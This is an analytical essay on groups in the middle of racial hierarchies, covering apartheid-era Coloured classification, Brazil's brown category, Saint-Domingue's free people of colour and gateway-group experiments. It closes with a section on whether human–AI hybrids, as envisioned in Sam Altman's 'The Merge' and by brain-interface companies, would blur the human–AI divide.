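During the legal dispute over the vote, officials were compiling a racial register of the whole population. The Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, but excluded anyone who looked white and was generally accepted as Coloured. A "native" was someone who was, or was generally accepted as, a member of an African race or tribe. A Coloured person was anyone who was neither white nor native.

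Under the Act, anyone could also go to the local magistrate's office and look through a list of names and classifications. They could object to another person's classification by swearing an affidavit and depositing ten pounds, which the state refunded only if a board agreed with the objection. People who disagreed with a board about their own race could appeal to the Supreme Court.

*The Case of Race Classification and Reclassification under Apartheid* (Bowker and Star, 2020) describes how a person's racial category determined where he or she could live and work. The tests used to assign people to categories were crude. Accounts from the period describe one in which a pencil pushed into a person's hair had to fall out for that person to count as Coloured. According to *Race as Common Sense* (2014), the policy's designers explicitly recognised that racial categories were constructs but went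 ahead anyway.

### Mr Goliath goes to court

The Director of Census classified a man named Goliath as a native, and Goliath objected that he was Coloured. The classification mattered because African men had to carry passes and could not move freely to a city to look for work. A board rejected his objection. It wanted him to prove his case beyond reasonable doubt, as a prosecutor must in a criminal trial.

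Yvonne Erasmus describes Goliath's 1956 appeal in *Negotiating racial boundaries*. The judge required the Director to prove that Goliath was more likely than not a native. He defined a native as someone with mostly African ancestry, even if that person had lived all his life among Coloured people, had a Coloured wife and spoke no African language. Goliath's appearance showed that he had some African ancestors, but it could not show that most of his ancestors were African, because children of the same parents can look very different.

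Goliath won, as did everyone else whose appeal over a racial boundary reached the published law reports in the 1950s. But he won for lack of proof, and on the judge's reasoning he could have counted as a native on the evidence of a few documents about his grandparents, whatever his wife and neighbours thought. In the same year, another judge read the Act differently in the case of a man named Lambert. That judge thought only someone of wholly African descent was a native in fact, and that for anyone else it depended on how the community regarded them.

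The boundary with whites was just as uncertain. In the case of a couple named Du Preez, the board listed nine conditions for acceptance as white. Applicants had to live among white people, speak and behave like them, and give up any relatives who were not unquestionably white. In 1967 a judge ruled that a person could fail one of these conditions and still be white. The board's test was therefore stricter than the courts', and it still applied to anyone who could not afford to appeal.

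Erasmus found 38 appeals over racial boundaries in the law reports for 1956 to 1974. Individuals got the result they wanted in 28 of them, including nine of the ten who asked to move from native to Coloured and 12 of the 17 who asked to move from Coloured to white. These people are not a fair sample, since they had lawyers and most of their cases set precedents. The government amended the Act repeatedly, partly in response to rulings it disliked.

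Salient's *Race and Colour* (1972) explained to students in New Zealand that by 1972 a person who looked white and whom everyone accepted as white could not be legally white if officials had classified a natural parent as Coloured. A 1969 amendment had also moved the burden of proof to the individual. An opposition member complained in the debate that this made everyone who was not African a Coloured person until they proved otherwise (Hansard's *House of Assembly*, 1969). Individuals won 18 of 21 reported appeals in the 1960s but only 7 of 14 in the 1970s. These numbers are too small to show how much the amendment contributed to the decline.

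### A job from one office, an eviction from another

In February 1966 the government reserved District Six, a crowded and mostly Coloured area beside central Cape Town, for whites. It did so under the Group Areas Act, which was also used to remove Durban's Indians. Over the next fifteen years or so, officials moved about 60,000 people out, many of them to the Cape Flats, a sandy plain far from their jobs. Bulldozers flattened nearly everything except the churches and mosques. The state built a college on part of the site, but much of the land stayed empty.

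Forced removals may have strengthened the Coloured identity they were based on. In a chapter of Adhikari's collection, Henry Trotter draws on more than 100 life-history interviews with people who had lost their homes in Cape Town. The state had rehoused them among other Coloured people with the same experience. They told each other stories about the old streets for decades, and Trotter argues that this shared loss became part of what it meant to be Coloured in the city. In another chapter, Christiaan Beyers points out that Africans are missing from these stories. The authorities had expelled many of them from District Six much earlier, and Coloured people's accounts came to dominate its history.

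The government that cleared District Six also protected Coloured workers from competition with Africans. From the mid-1950s, an employer in the western Cape could generally hire an African only if no Coloured worker was available. Officials sent many Africans, often women and children, back to rural reserves in the east, and for years they built almost no family housing for Africans in Cape Town. The policy lasted until the mid-1980s.

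The protection worked only against people lower in the hierarchy. Since the 1920s governments had also protected white workers from Coloured ones, sometimes through rules that did not mention race. An act of 1922 required apprentices to have a level of schooling that few Coloured schools offered. Another, in 1925, set high minimum wages in key industries, which stopped Coloured workers from getting jobs by accepting lower pay than whites.

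A Coloured machinist in 1970 might therefore have owed her factory job to one rule and lost her house in District Six under another. Both rules depended on the racial classification on her identity card, so abolishing the population register would also have removed her protection at work. Politicians therefore found it easier to defend the group's small advantages than to attack the system that produced them. The alternative was an alliance with Africans, which most Coloured leaders considered unattractive or impossible.

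### The offer of a separate chamber

In the 1970s more people began to consider that alliance. Steve Biko and the other students who led the Black Consciousness movement used "black" for everyone the law oppressed, including Coloured people and Indians. Many Coloured students adopted the idea and stopped calling themselves Coloured. When the revolt that began in the African township of Soweto in 1976 reached Cape Town, Coloured pupils joined it, and police shot some of them.

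The government of P. W. Botha, prime minister since 1978, then tried to win Coloured people over. The constitution of 1983 created a parliament with three chambers, with 178 seats for whites, 85 for Coloured people and 45 for Indians. Each chamber controlled its own group's schools, housing and similar matters. Bills on matters that affected everyone went to each chamber separately. If the chambers disagreed, the President's Council, which the National Party controlled, decided. Africans, who were more than two-thirds of the population, got no chamber. This fits the status-gap account, under which a threatened elite would be expected to offer the middle group a better position in return for support against the majority.

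The Labour Party, the largest legal Coloured party, accepted the offer and said it would fight apartheid from inside. Opponents formed the United Democratic Front, an alliance of hundreds of churches, unions and civic groups. They launched it in August 1983 in Mitchell's Plain, a large Coloured township on the Cape Flats, and called for a boycott. About 30 percent of registered voters took part in the Coloured election in August 1984. Many people had never registered, so probably less than a fifth of those entitled to vote did so.

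Some people stayed away from the polls for reasons other than principle. Police detained leading boycotters just before the election, some voters feared the activists, and others saw no point in electing a chamber with so little power. But hardly anybody can have thought the government had won over the Coloured population. Allan Hendrickse, the Labour leader, joined Botha's cabinet but found the partnership limited. When he swam at a whites-only beach in January 1987, Botha made him apologise.

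### Why the same group voted for its old rulers

Ten years after the boycott, in South Africa's first election open to all adults, the National Party won the Western Cape with about 53 percent of the vote. The African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's party, got 33 percent there but won easily nationally. An estimated two-thirds of the province's Coloured voters chose the National Party. The party had taken Coloured people off the common voters' roll in 1956, and it now depended on their votes in the only province it won. Its labour policy had also helped it win there by keeping Africans out of the region.

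Adhikari thinks that observers misread the 1980s, because rejecting the name "Coloured" was never a mass movement and some of its promoters did not believe in it themselves. Rashid Seria and Moegsien Williams, newspaper activists he interviewed in 1998, knew that they were denying the existence of Coloured people while aiming their paper at them. In his view, most Coloured people had kept their old hopes and fears throughout, and the National Party's campaign appealed to both. He criticises other studies of the vote for concentrating on short-term, practical calculations.

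He gives those calculations too little weight. The government had stopped enforcing the pass laws in 1986, and Africans were moving to Cape Town in large numbers. A factory worker on a waiting list for a house had reason to worry about a party whose supporters were waiting for houses too. A teacher with a secure job had less to fear, and the ANC did better among educated Coloured voters. Identity also did not produce the same result everywhere. In the Northern Cape, where Coloured people were also the largest group, the ANC came first, which would have been almost impossible without many of their votes.

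A Coloured voter could also boycott the 1984 election and vote for the National Party in 1994 without a great change of mind, because it was possible to resent white domination and distrust the ANC too. In 1984 the party was offering a junior position while still enforcing the Group Areas Act. By 1994 it had repealed the main apartheid laws and was asking for votes as a check on majority rule. Many Coloured people at the time described themselves as the jam in a sandwich, squeezed between two thick slices.

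### White enough, black enough

Parliament repealed the Population Registration Act in 1991, and no board now decides anyone's race. The state still uses the racial categories to measure and correct the effects of apartheid, but people classify themselves on forms. In *What's in a name?*, Posel notes the paradox that the constitution is committed to non-racialism while people still experience race as a real division. A common complaint is that Coloured people were not white enough under apartheid and are not black enough now, although employment law counts them as black and they therefore qualify for preference over white men.

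Coloured people still rank between Africans and whites in average income and unemployment, which does not support the idea that they have fallen to the bottom. Statistics South Africa's household survey for 2022–23, published in January 2025, put average yearly household income at about 144,000 rand for Africans, 261,000 for Coloured people and 676,000 for whites. Its labour surveys for 2025 put unemployment at well over a third among Africans, between a fifth and a quarter among Coloured people and under a tenth among whites.

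In education, however, young Coloured people have in recent years been less likely to attend university than young Africans, and far less likely than young whites, according to Council on Higher Education figures. The townships of the Cape Flats also have some of the highest murder rates in the world, and much of the killing is gang violence. National averages are a poor guide to the prospects of people who live there.

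Some evidence supports the complaint about jobs. South Africa's prison service set staffing targets from the make-up of the national population, so it aimed for 8.8 percent Coloured staff even in the Western Cape, where they were about half of the workforce, and it refused posts to qualified Coloured officers. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that an employer could turn down Coloured applicants where they were over-represented, but that the prison service had acted unlawfully by ignoring the regional population. In 2010 Jimmy Manyi, a senior labour official, said on television that there were too many Coloured people in the Western Cape and that they should spread out. When the recording surfaced a year later, Trevor Manuel, an ANC minister whom apartheid officials had classified as Coloured, publicly called him a racist.

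National rules have since become less specific. The employment targets the government issued in April 2025 cover all the preferred groups together, divided by sex but not by race. An employer could therefore meet them by hiring mostly Coloured people or hardly any.

Land claims have moved slowly. The first former residents returned to new homes in District Six in 2004, but twenty years later the state had built fewer than 300 homes there, and some claimants had died waiting. The restitution law covers only land lost after June 1913, and the Khoisan had lost most of theirs long before. Some Coloured activists now call themselves Khoisan and claim recognition as the country's first people. Adhikari sees part of this movement as an attempt to replace the old relative privilege with a new one. Parliament passed a law in 2019 to recognise Khoisan leaders, but in 2023 the Constitutional Court found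 it invalid because parliament had not consulted the public properly.

"Targeted by both sides" is therefore a poor description of Coloured people's position. White governments targeted them by law for decades, but no government since 1994 has taken away their votes or cleared their neighbourhoods, and Africans have carried out no campaign of violence against them. The prison service's quotas harmed particular officers, but the quotas came from applying a national percentage to a province it did not fit, and the officers could go to court and win. "Neglected" fits most of the evidence better, although Africans in the shack settlements next to Coloured townships could make the same complaint, often with more reason.

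Some of the neglect is due to Coloured people being a small minority. Adhikari argues that democracy includes them fully as individuals but gives them little chance to pursue aims as a group. They have had more influence in the Western Cape, where their votes have helped keep the Democratic Alliance, the ANC's main rival, in power since 2009. In 2024 the Patriotic Alliance, a smaller party that draws much of its support from Coloured voters, won nine seats in the national parliament, and its leader joined the cabinet. But even their advantage in the Western Cape is shrinking. Their share of the province's population fell from 54 percent in 1996 to 42 percent in 2022, largely because Africans are now free to move there.

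## When a group in the middle softens a dividing line, and when it hardens it

Other societies with as much racial mixture as South Africa drew their dividing lines elsewhere or less sharply. The comparison is clearer if we first separate three changes that people often confuse.

*Why Islam is like Spanish* (Zolberg and Long, 1999) compared Muslims in Europe with Spanish speakers in the United States and described how each group might come to belong. A person can cross the dividing line, as an Anglo-Indian clerk did when he passed as European. The line can shift to include a whole group, as it did in the mid-twentieth century when Americans who had thought of their country as Protestant began to count Catholics and Jews as full members. Or the line can blur, as it has for Turkish immigrants to Germany, who since June 2024 have been able to become German citizens without giving up their Turkish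 citizenship.

Crossing a line leaves it where it was. The clerk who passed as European needed the European category to be worth entering, and he did not want it opened to everybody. Shifting the line changes who is inside but usually leaves somebody else out. White Protestants accepted Catholics and Jews while most of them still kept black Americans at a distance. Only blurring the line makes it harder to sort people. The sociologist Richard Alba calls a line "bright" when nobody doubts who belongs on which side. His paper *Connecting the Dots between Boundary Change and Large-Scale Assimilation with Zolbergian Clues* (2010) applies these ideas to the question of when a majority will tolerate large-scale assimilation.

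None of the three has to last. The sociologist Andreas Wimmer describes assimilation as reversible and dependent on power, and he doubts that it follows simply from two groups becoming more alike. In his theory, people choose whether to cross a line, move it or defend it depending on the institutions, distribution of power and political alliances around them. A mixed family might therefore face a blurred line in one decade and a bright one in the next, even if the family itself hasn't changed.

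### One drop in the United States

In 1662 the colony of Virginia ruled that a child was free or enslaved according to the mother's condition. A planter who had children with a woman he enslaved therefore owned them. This rule meant that most people of mixed descent were enslaved from birth, but it did not define how much African ancestry made a free person black. In 1785 Virginia set the threshold at one grandparent. It lowered the threshold to one-sixteenth in 1910, and in 1924 it defined a white person as someone with no trace of non-white ancestry. The 1924 law made an exception for people with one-sixteenth or less American Indian ancestry, because some of the state's leading families claimed descent from Pocahontas.

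The 1924 definition is a version of the one-drop rule, under which any known African ancestor makes a person black. It became general law in the South only in the early twentieth century. Before the Civil War, Charleston and New Orleans had well-off communities of free people of mixed descent, some of whom owned slaves, and many white people treated them as a separate class. These communities lost standing in the 1850s, as the conflict over slavery worsened and white Southerners preparing to defend slavery became less willing to accept people whose existence complicated that defense. In 1859 Arkansas ordered free black people, including those of mixed descent, to leave the state by the new year or face enslavement.

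The federal census kept a middle category for longer. In most censuses from 1850 to 1920, enumerators could write "mulatto", a word for people of mixed African and European descent that many now find offensive. In 1930 the Census Bureau told them to record anyone with any African ancestry as Negro. Saperstein and Gullickson's *A “Mulatto Escape Hatch” in the United States?* followed individuals between censuses and found that many moved between "black" and "mulatto", in both directions. Among Southern men, the chance of being recorded as mulatto was linked to changes in their occupational status since the previous census. So status could affect an American's recorded race too. But the segregation laws treated both categories alike, so a man whose record changed from black to mulatto still had to sit in the same railway carriage.

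That common treatment came from a rule meant to protect white supremacy, but it also helped to unite the people who eventually overturned the segregation laws. Light-skinned and dark-skinned people went to the same schools and churches, and educated families of mixed descent supplied many of the black movement's leaders. Walter White, who ran the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People from 1929 to 1955, had blond hair and blue eyes. He sometimes passed as white to investigate lynchings, but he lived as a black man. Prejudice about colour persisted inside the group, and in a national survey of 1979–80 lighter-skinned black Americans had more schooling and higher incomes than darker ones. Still, hardly anyone could improve their legal position by separating from the rest of the group.

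### Brazil's escape hatch

Brazil received far more enslaved Africans than the United States did, and it abolished slavery only in 1888. Afterwards it passed no laws separating the races in schools, on trains or in marriage. Its census has long had a category, *pardo* (brown), between *preto* (black) and *branco* (white). In the 2022 census, 45 percent of Brazilians chose brown, 43 percent white and 10 percent black.

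In *Neither Black nor White* (1971), the American historian Carl Degler argued that the mulatto's place in Brazil was an "escape hatch" for black people that the United States lacked. Colonial Brazil had few white settlers, so free people of mixed descent did skilled and supervisory work that white people did further north. Their rank depended on looks, money and education, so it was hard to say who counted as white. That made it hard to write laws separating the races, and it gave poor black families some hope that their grandchildren would rise. On this account, Brazil had less racial conflict because it never had two clear sides. Degler also saw a drawback, because the people best placed to lead a black movement could escape being classed as black.

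Many Brazilian and foreign observers had been even more hopeful. *Color of Child Mortality in Brazil, 1950–2000* describes the anthropologist Charles Wagley's prediction that the contrast between a dark lower class and a white upper class would fade as more people moved up in class. Wagley also noticed signs of racial prejudice in the big cities. The sociologist Florestan Fernandes was already arguing in 1964 that Brazil was no racial democracy. In the late 1970s, Carlos Hasenbalg and Nelson do Valle Silva analyzed census and survey data and found that brown Brazilians were nearly as disadvantaged as black ones.

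Recent official figures look much the same. The table shows 2021 data (2020 for the homicide rate) that IBGE, Brazil's statistics office, published in 2022.

| | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly earnings (reais) | 3,099 | 1,814 | 1,764 |
| Below the poverty line of $5.50 a day | 18.6% | 38.4% | 34.5% |
| Unemployed | 11.3% | 16.2% | 16.5% |
| Homicides per 100,000 people | 11.5 | 34.1 | 21.9 |

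Brown workers earned 59 percent as much as white workers, and black workers earned 57 percent. Brown people did worse than black people on poverty and homicide. By these measures, being brown rather than black offered almost no escape from disadvantage.

Degler's defenders could reply that successful brown people who call themselves white have used the escape hatch, but the statistics count them as white, which makes the earnings gap between whites and browns look larger. If so, the gap should be smaller when someone else decides who is white. Edward Telles and Nelson Lim tested this in 1998 with a national survey that recorded both how people classified themselves and how the interviewer classified them. After adjusting for education and other differences between workers, they found the opposite: whites earned 17 percent more than browns by self-classification and 26 percent more by the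 interviewers' classification. The test is not perfect, because interviewers may also see a well-dressed man as paler than he is.

The same study found that black workers earned 12 or 13 percent less than comparable brown workers. This advantage is not visible in the table, partly because more brown people live in the poorer north and north-east. Degler was therefore right that Brazil has a middle, though it is much closer to the bottom than to the top.

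His claim about conflict is harder to test, since a country can be very unequal and still fairly friendly. In *Race in Another America* (2004), Telles finds that Brazilians of different colours live near one another and marry far more easily than Americans do, but that the gap in income and power between them is wider. In the 2010 census, the partners in about three in ten Brazilian couples belonged to different colour categories. Brazil has also had nothing like the American race riots of 1919. But violence can fall mostly on one group without open racial conflict. Brazilian police kill about 6,000 people a year, and more than four in five of those whose race is recorded are black or brown.

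Brazil's rulers welcomed racial mixture without thinking the races were equal. The historian Thomas Skidmore argues in *Fact and Myth* that the elite could believe in white superiority and still deny that the country had a racial problem, because it expected mixture to absorb the darker population. The government subsidised European immigration for the same reason. Under this ideology, people were supposed to cross the racial line only toward whiteness, which left the ranking of the races unchanged.

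### How a middle tier might hold a hierarchy up

Many Brazilians with African ancestry have preferred to be called brown, which is odd if the material reward is small. The encyclopedia entry *Mulatto Escape Hatch* suggests that the belief in a way out may matter more than the way out itself, since calling oneself brown offers some escape from the stigma of being black. It adds that the middle category makes it harder for people with different amounts of African ancestry to organise together against inequality, and cites black Americans as a contrast.

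The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva turned this into a forecast for the United States. In articles from the early 2000s, one of them written with Karen Glover, he argued that the country was moving from two racial tiers to three, as in much of Latin America. The top tier would be whites, including some assimilated Latinos and people of mixed descent. The middle tier would be "honorary whites", such as Japanese, Chinese and Indian Americans, lighter-skinned Latinos and most multiracial people. The bottom tier would be a "collective black" made up of Black Americans, dark-skinned Latinos and poorer Asian groups such as the Hmong.

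He expected the middle tier to make the order more stable. Its members would have something to lose, so they would distance themselves from the people below them. Whites could point to the success of honorary whites as evidence that race no longer held anyone back. People at the bottom would direct some of their anger at the middle, much as in the status-gap account of trading minorities. And since the middle's position would depend on whites' approval, whites could withdraw that status in a crisis, as the American government did with Japanese Americans in 1942.

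Twenty years later, the evidence for three tiers is mixed. Some groups do face sharper dividing lines than others. Among American newlyweds in 2015, 29 percent of Asians, 27 percent of Hispanics and 18 percent of black people had a spouse of another race or ethnicity, according to the Pew Research Center. In a Pew survey that year, 69 percent of multiracial adults with some black ancestry said that most strangers would see them as black. Jennifer Lee and Frank Bean read such patterns as a move towards two tiers, black and non-black, with Asians and Latinos gradually joining the upper one. If they are right, the middle tier will disappear. Bonilla-Silva's theory requires it to last, but the people he places in it have little in common and may not think of themselves as a tier.

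### Saint-Domingue, where the middle went to war

A group in the middle can also act for itself, as the free people of colour did in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. The theory of the stabilising middle treats members of such groups as rather passive.

King, in *The Gens de Couleur*, puts the number of free people of colour in Saint-Domingue at 20,000 to 30,000 in 1790. The colony had somewhat more whites than that, and about half a million enslaved people. Some free people of colour were planters who owned hundreds of slaves, and the richest were often of mixed descent and lived near their white relatives. Their spokesmen said they owned a third of the colony's plantation property and a quarter of its slaves, which was probably an exaggeration. They also served in the militia and made up most of the rural police, who caught runaways, so like the armed Anglo-Indians on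 the platform, they guarded an order that ranked them below whites.

Macmillan's history textbook notes that slaveholders in Saint-Domingue freed a surprising number of people, mostly their own children, and that France's slave code gave those they freed the same legal status as whites. But from the 1760s, as the free people of colour grew richer, officials barred them from medicine and law, stopped them from using white families' names and regulated their clothes. Landless white immigrants had a particular interest in these rules, because being white was their only advantage over a free man of colour who owned an indigo estate.

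When the French Revolution declared in August 1789 that all men were born free and equal, property-owning men of colour in Paris asked for the dividing line to move. Brown University's *The French Revolution and the Free People of Color* describes a pamphlet in which they argued that the declaration applied to them, and cited the old slave code in support. Julien Raimond, a planter with one African grandparent, told the French that slavery would be safer if the colony ranked people by property instead of colour. He wanted wealthy free people of colour on the upper side, with a firm line between free and enslaved.

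Vincent Ogé, a merchant from the same class, returned from Paris in 1790 and demanded political rights for all free citizens. Macmillan's *Revolutionary Aspirations in Saint-Domingue* recounts that the colony's assembly refused, Ogé led several hundred men in a revolt, and colonial officials defeated, tortured and executed him. He had not called on the enslaved to join him. In May 1791 the National Assembly in Paris granted rights to free people of colour who had property and whose parents had both been free. The decree covered only a small part of the group, yet the white planters were furious and the governor refused to carry it out. The National Assembly withdrew it in September.

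By then enslaved people in the north had begun a much larger revolt, in August 1791, burning plantations and killing planters. Free people of colour in the west had also taken up arms and recruited several hundred enslaved men to fight beside them. When the whites there offered terms, the leaders of the free people of colour accepted and agreed to deport the enslaved soldiers. Whites killed many of the deported men. France then needed allies, and on 4 April 1792 it gave all free men equal rights whatever their colour. The historian Robert Stein dates the end of "free men of colour" as a legal category to that day. The planters had refused for years to ally with free people of colour, and agreed to share power with them only when facing ruin.

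The 1792 law shifted the legal dividing line from colour to freedom, much as Raimond had wanted. That settlement lasted little more than a year. France's commissioners in the colony began to abolish slavery in 1793, to win over the rebels, and Paris confirmed abolition in 1794. Free men of colour who had wanted equality with whites now had to accept equality with their former slaves. Some of the planters among them sided with a British invasion that promised to keep slavery. Others, including the general André Rigaud, stayed with France and came to govern the south.

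In June 1799 Rigaud went to war with Toussaint Louverture, who had been born a slave and now commanded most of the colony. Toussaint accused Rigaud's party of colour prejudice. Historians disagree about how far prejudice explains the war. Most of Rigaud's soldiers were black, some officers of mixed descent fought for Toussaint, and both men wanted to rule. But many of Rigaud's supporters came from the old free class and feared losing their place under Toussaint. Toussaint's forces won in 1800, and his general Jean-Jacques Dessalines carried out reprisals in the south. Estimates of the number killed range from a few hundred to 10,000.

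The two sides joined forces in 1802, after a French army arrived and news spread that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. Rigaud's former officer Alexandre Pétion went over to Dessalines, and together they drove the French out. Haiti's constitution of 1805 then declared that its citizens would be known only as blacks, including the Poles and Germans it had naturalised. This was the most inclusive way to shift the dividing line, but it did not last. After officers murdered Dessalines in 1806, the country split for 14 years between Pétion's republic in the south and a northern state under Henri Christophe, who had been born a slave. Colour remained an issue in Haitian politics long afterwards.

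At each stage the group's loyalty depended on which dividing line its members thought they could move. They upheld slavery while that seemed the way to equality with whites, and fought the whites when it did not. A middle tier stabilises a hierarchy only as long as those above keep rewarding its support. The planters had begun to withdraw those rewards a generation before the revolt.

### Experiments with gateway groups

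Psychologists have tested whether merely knowing about a group in the middle changes how the two sides feel about each other. Levy, Saguy and colleagues call such a group a gateway in *Ingroups, outgroups, and the gateway groups between* (2017). Their main example is the Arab citizens of Israel, who share citizenship with Israeli Jews and a national identity with Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza.

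Two experiments in *Bridges or Barriers?* (Levy, Saguy and colleagues, 2017) used invented groups. The researchers divided people by trivial preferences and asked them to share out resources. Some participants knew of only their own group and one outgroup. The rest also knew of a third group that had something in common with both. Those who knew of the third group gave more to the outgroup, divided resources equally more often and were more willing to meet outgroup members. The result was the same when small teams in a laboratory made the decisions together. Since nobody had any history with these groups, the effect had to come from the way the groups overlapped.

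In a further experiment, Jewish Israelis saw survey results in which most Arab citizens felt both Israeli and Palestinian and saw no contradiction between the two. Compared with people who saw no such survey, they allocated more to Palestinians and were less supportive of aggressive policies against them. The experiment measured only questionnaire answers and choices in an allocation task, not behavior outside the study.

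*Ingroup love, outgroup hate, and the gateway group effect*, a later American study by Levy, Galinsky and colleagues, shows the size of the effect more clearly. In it, 173 non-Muslim Americans each read one of four articles. The first reported that most Muslim Americans felt mainly American, the second that they felt mainly Muslim, and the third that they felt both equally. The fourth was about astronomy. The readers then rated Muslim Americans, and Muslims outside the United States, on measures such as stereotypes, perceived threat and support for an immigration ban.

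People who had read that Muslim Americans felt mainly Muslim had more negative attitudes toward Muslim Americans than people who had read that they felt both Muslim and American (p = 0.032). Their attitudes toward Muslims abroad were also more negative, though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The effect was small, since the published test statistics imply that the choice of article explained about 4 percent of the variation in attitudes. The researchers also excluded 27 people who misremembered the article or did not believe it, and in a real conflict these people might matter most.

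However, readers who learned that Muslim Americans felt mainly American were just as positive as those who learned that they felt both, so the second identity had no measurable effect. Readers seem to have responded to Muslim Americans' claim to share their identity. Levy and colleagues expected this and call it ingroup love. It makes the middle group's welcome depend on declaring loyalty, and they cite other research in which people punished someone with two identities for appearing loyal to the other side. They also cite a study in which people reacted as badly to a strong dual identity as to a purely foreign one.

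*Complex Social Identities and Intergroup Relations*, by Levy, Zezelj and colleagues, also found the effect in the western Balkans, where one of the gateway groups was children of mixed Serb and Bosniak families. Participants who read about a group with both identities saw the two peoples as closer and had more faith in the group as a bridge between them. But in another experiment, Serbs felt more positive towards Bosniaks when the group was described as at ease with both identities than when it was described as torn between them.

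Levy, Halperin and colleagues applied the idea to black and white Americans in *Inter-racial Gateways*. Participants looked at photographs in what they thought was a memory exercise, and those whose set included biracial faces scored lower on a measure of racism. A footnote in the 2017 review by Levy et al. says this happened only among people who already favoured a hierarchy between groups. It is encouraging that the effect appeared among these people, but an effect found only in a subgroup needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

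All these studies measured attitudes minutes after participants read a short text or saw a few pictures, and the study of Muslim Americans asked only members of the majority. The same team warned in 2017 that a gateway group could become a barrier, because each side might treat its members as a "fifth column" or as traitors, but noted that nobody had yet tested this. Outside the laboratory, both Jewish Israelis and other Palestinians have often marginalised Arab citizens of Israel. Free people of colour in Saint-Domingue also declared an attachment to both sides, but in 1791 this did not improve white planters' attitudes towards the enslaved.

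### What lets a line blur

Governments can treat a middle group of a few percent as an exception, as the British did with Anglo-Indians. Sorting people becomes harder when the middle group is nearly half the population, as in Brazil, or more than half, as in Mexico. Mexico went furthest in softening the line. In 1822, soon after independence, its government forbade officials and priests to record citizens' racial origins. By 1921, when the census counted 59 percent of Mexicans as mixed, the old Spanish ranking of mixtures was no longer in official use. But people who lived in indigenous communities and spoke indigenous languages stayed at the bottom, so the line remained fairly clear there even though it had blurred near the top of society. In the Western Cape, apartheid officials still sorted people even though the middle group was large.

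How people cross the line also matters. Passing as white was a narrow route that required secrecy and often cut people off from their parents. Someone who can cross through marriage, school, work or a change of religion can keep relatives on both sides, and those relatives have a reason to dislike the line. Alba argues that such routes stay open only when newcomers can rise without pushing others down. He points to the decades after the Second World War, when American universities and office jobs grew so fast that the children of Jewish and Italian immigrants could join the middle class without taking places from Protestants. In India in the 1920s, by contrast, every Anglo-Indian guard held a post that an Indian applicant wanted.

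Institutions can harden a dividing line again by requiring people to belong to a single group. In the Bosnian census of 1991, more than 5% of people gave their nationality as "Yugoslav", many of them from mixed families. War broke out the next year, and armed men sorted people as Serbs, Croats or Muslims regardless of what they called themselves. The 1995 peace agreement put these categories into the constitution. Bosnia's presidency has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member, and a citizen who will not declare for one of the three cannot stand. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this discriminated against a Jewish and a Roma politician, but the country's parties could not agree on a change.

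Such rules can have good motives. The Bosnian one ended a war by guaranteeing each side a share of power. In 2012 Brazil reserved places at its federal universities for groups that included black and brown students, and many universities later set up panels to inspect applicants' appearance, because some who had always lived as white were claiming the places. Programs to reduce inequality have to define who qualifies, which gives people a reason to be on one side. *Who Is Black, White, or Mixed Race?* (2014), by Telles and Tianna Paschel, used surveys from 2010 and 2012, mostly before that law took effect, and found that better-off Brazilians were already choosing "white" or "black" over the middle category. Brazil's middle group may be losing its better-off members, while the American census has made room for a middle group by letting people tick more than one race since 2000.

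A dividing line is also less likely to blur while a powerful party gains from keeping the middle group separate. British India's railways reserved jobs for Anglo-Indians, and the planters of Saint-Domingue relied on free men of colour to catch runaways. Both arrangements rewarded the people in the middle for staying there. But the lack of a patron does not by itself blur the line. White Southerners in the 1850s no longer wanted a middle class of colour, and they pushed it down among the enslaved. If a small group has no patron and few ways across the line, the line may move above the group and leave it on the same side as the people at the bottom.

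## Would hybrid groups erase the line between humans and AIs?

Supporters of a merger between humans and AI hope that so many beings will combine silicon with living tissue, in so many proportions, that nobody could draw a line between the two kinds. Even in Brazil and Mexico, mixing only partly erased the lines between groups.

The best-known argument for merging comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He argued that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict. He thought that superhuman AI would arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first, so humans would face such a rival. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because everyone should want a single team whose members care about one another. Otherwise, he guessed, humans might create digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch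 of evolution.

But members of the same species also fight over who rules. Rigaud and Toussaint both led mostly black armies in Saint-Domingue, and they still fought a war over who would govern it. A merge might remove one reason for choosing sides, but it would not by itself make people care about each other, although Altman assumes it would.

Other supporters mainly want humans to keep up. Hyperdimensional's *I love those who do not know how to live*, an essay that quotes Altman, predicts that people will need breakthroughs, including an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", to keep their grasp on the world. Someone who merges with AI to keep up doesn't particularly need the line between humans and AIs to disappear, and may be content to leave everyone else behind.

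Hybrids would erase the line between humans and AIs only if there were many of them and they filled the range between human and machine without large gaps. Every powerful institution would also have to stop sorting them into two classes. Their interests would have to be as mixed as their make-up, because hybrids who side with humans or with AIs leave the line where it was.

### Hundreds of millions of users, a few dozen implants

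Altman defined the merge loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He believed it had already begun, because phones, social media and search engines were steering what people did, felt and thought.

On that definition, a large part of humanity is already hybrid. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article in *The Nation* attacking the idea of merging, the philosopher Torres (2026) says that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. When Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write a whole assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. Torres agrees with Altman that this use of chatbots is a small step towards merging, because students who suddenly lost the chatbot might feel the loss like a reversible brain injury.

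However, nobody would doubt that a teenager who gets an AI to write his essays is human, whereas in Brazil a census-taker and a householder could honestly disagree about whether the householder was white. The loose definition makes hybrids numerous by counting people whom nobody would place between humans and AIs.

Under a stricter definition, which counts only uploads and people whose nervous systems connect to machines, there are very few hybrids. Neuralink had implanted devices in a few dozen people by late 2026, and no uploads existed. Altman and others launched a rival company, Merge Labs, in January 2026. It hopes to connect brains to AI using molecules and ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), it raised $252 million but describes its plans "in decades rather than years". OpenAI, which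 invested in the company, claims in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that such devices will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. Altman was more cautious in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he expected many people to live much as they do now and at least some to "plug in".

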